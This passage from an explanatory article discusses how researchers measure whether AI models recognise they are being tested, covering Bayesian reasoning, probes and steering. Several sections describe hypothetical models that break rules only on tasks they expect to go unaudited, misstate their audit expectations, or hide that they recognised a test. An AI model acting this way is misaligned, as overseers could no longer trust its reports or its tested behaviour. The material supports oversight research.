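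If the probability did rise, Bayes' rule still requires that the system must expect its probabilities after seeing the evidence to average out to its prior. Suppose it thinks that 30 per cent of its tasks are tests, and gives actual tests an average probability of 0.8. If its view of how tests look is accurate, its average for real tasks must be about 0.09, because 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.09 is roughly 0.3. Training that makes a system better at spotting tests should therefore make it more confident during real tasks that it isn't being tested. Training that makes it more suspicious in general should make it less confident of this. In the audit game, the first change could lead to more violations in real use and the second to fewer. Overseers who measure awareness only during tests can't tell which change has happened.

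Rewording a question shouldn't change a rational system's belief, but it does change the measurements. Li and colleagues found that a model could score up to 0.08 lower on a fixed set of questions than on questions chosen for that model. The questions that worked best for one model sometimes did little better than chance for another.

All the models were also more likely to judge a real coding session to be real if a Claude model had taken part in it. This may be a reasonable inference from style or just a superficial association. Which model had produced a record explained 11 per cent of the variation in scores, so a developer could get a different estimate of its system's awareness by changing which models' conversations it used for comparison.

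### Reasons to misreport

A system that plans to break a rule and expects few audits has an incentive to claim that it expects many, because overseers who learned the truth might audit more.

The tests that Yamin and colleagues devised would catch some of these lies. Suppose a system always says that p is 0.9, but uses clues to work out which tasks overseers will audit, and violates only on the others. Audits will then be more common on the tasks where it complied, even though it stated the same probability every time, so it will fail the first test. If it has no clues and violates on every task, its choices never vary, so neither test has anything to compare. The system that always states half its real probability would pass both tests, and it wouldn't need a memory to do so, because each run only has to follow the same rule.

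A system that wants credit for its good behaviour also has a reason to hide that it has recognised a test. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on honest answers. A model that pretended not to recognise tests would score lower, so their results may understate what some models can do. Asking a model whether it is being tested may also prompt it to consider the possibility, which would make awareness look more common than it is.

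A false report isn't necessarily a lie, however. The models that misdescribed their own costs in the diagnosis study had nothing to gain from doing so. If a system's stated p doesn't match its behaviour, overseers can't use the statement as it stands, but the mismatch doesn't show that the system is trying to deceive them.

### What probes can add

A probe is a simple program that checks a network's internal activity for a particular piece of information. Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts that Hua and colleagues had used in 2025. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Heidari and colleagues averaged the difference in the model's activity between the two prompts to get a direction, and the probe scored other prompts by how far the model's activity lay along it.

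In all six models, the probe distinguished real conversations from questions in the honesty test, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer on the scale Li and colleagues use. It did worse than chance at some other layers, and choosing the best layer afterwards probably inflates the score. Random directions did not work as well, so the probe had picked up something specific. But real conversations and test questions differ in many ways, such as length and tidiness, so it is hard to be sure that the models were distinguishing real use from a test.

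The probe's scores correlated only weakly with signs of awareness in the models' answers. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction. The models may recognise tests without mentioning them, or the probe may measure something other than the belief that leads them to mention tests. There was also little variation to predict, since more than nine in ten answers showed no awareness.

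Heidari and colleagues then added the direction to four models' activity while the models were writing. Pushing the activity towards the evaluator side raised how much the models mentioned being tested by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction therefore affects what models say, but it may not have changed their beliefs. Increasing the activity associated with evaluators might make a model mention them, just as increasing the activity associated with any other topic might make it mention that topic.

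A probe's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the system's willingness to answer. If a system says it expects no audit but its internal activity resembles its activity in known tests, it deserves a closer look. But a probe's score is not a probability. To convert it into p, researchers would need some tasks on which they already knew what the system believed, and an overseer who varies the number of auditors needs the same. Researchers also have to label the probe's training examples. As Yamin and colleagues point out, this brings in outside information, so a successful probe may reveal a pattern that the researchers can use but the model doesn't.

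Developers sometimes don't need to know p, because they can weaken the pattern associated with tests and watch whether the system starts to misbehave. If it does, its good behaviour probably depended on thinking that it was being tested. If it doesn't, they may have weakened the wrong pattern, or not weakened it enough to matter. But Heidari and colleagues found that some stronger changes left Qwen3-32B producing empty answers.
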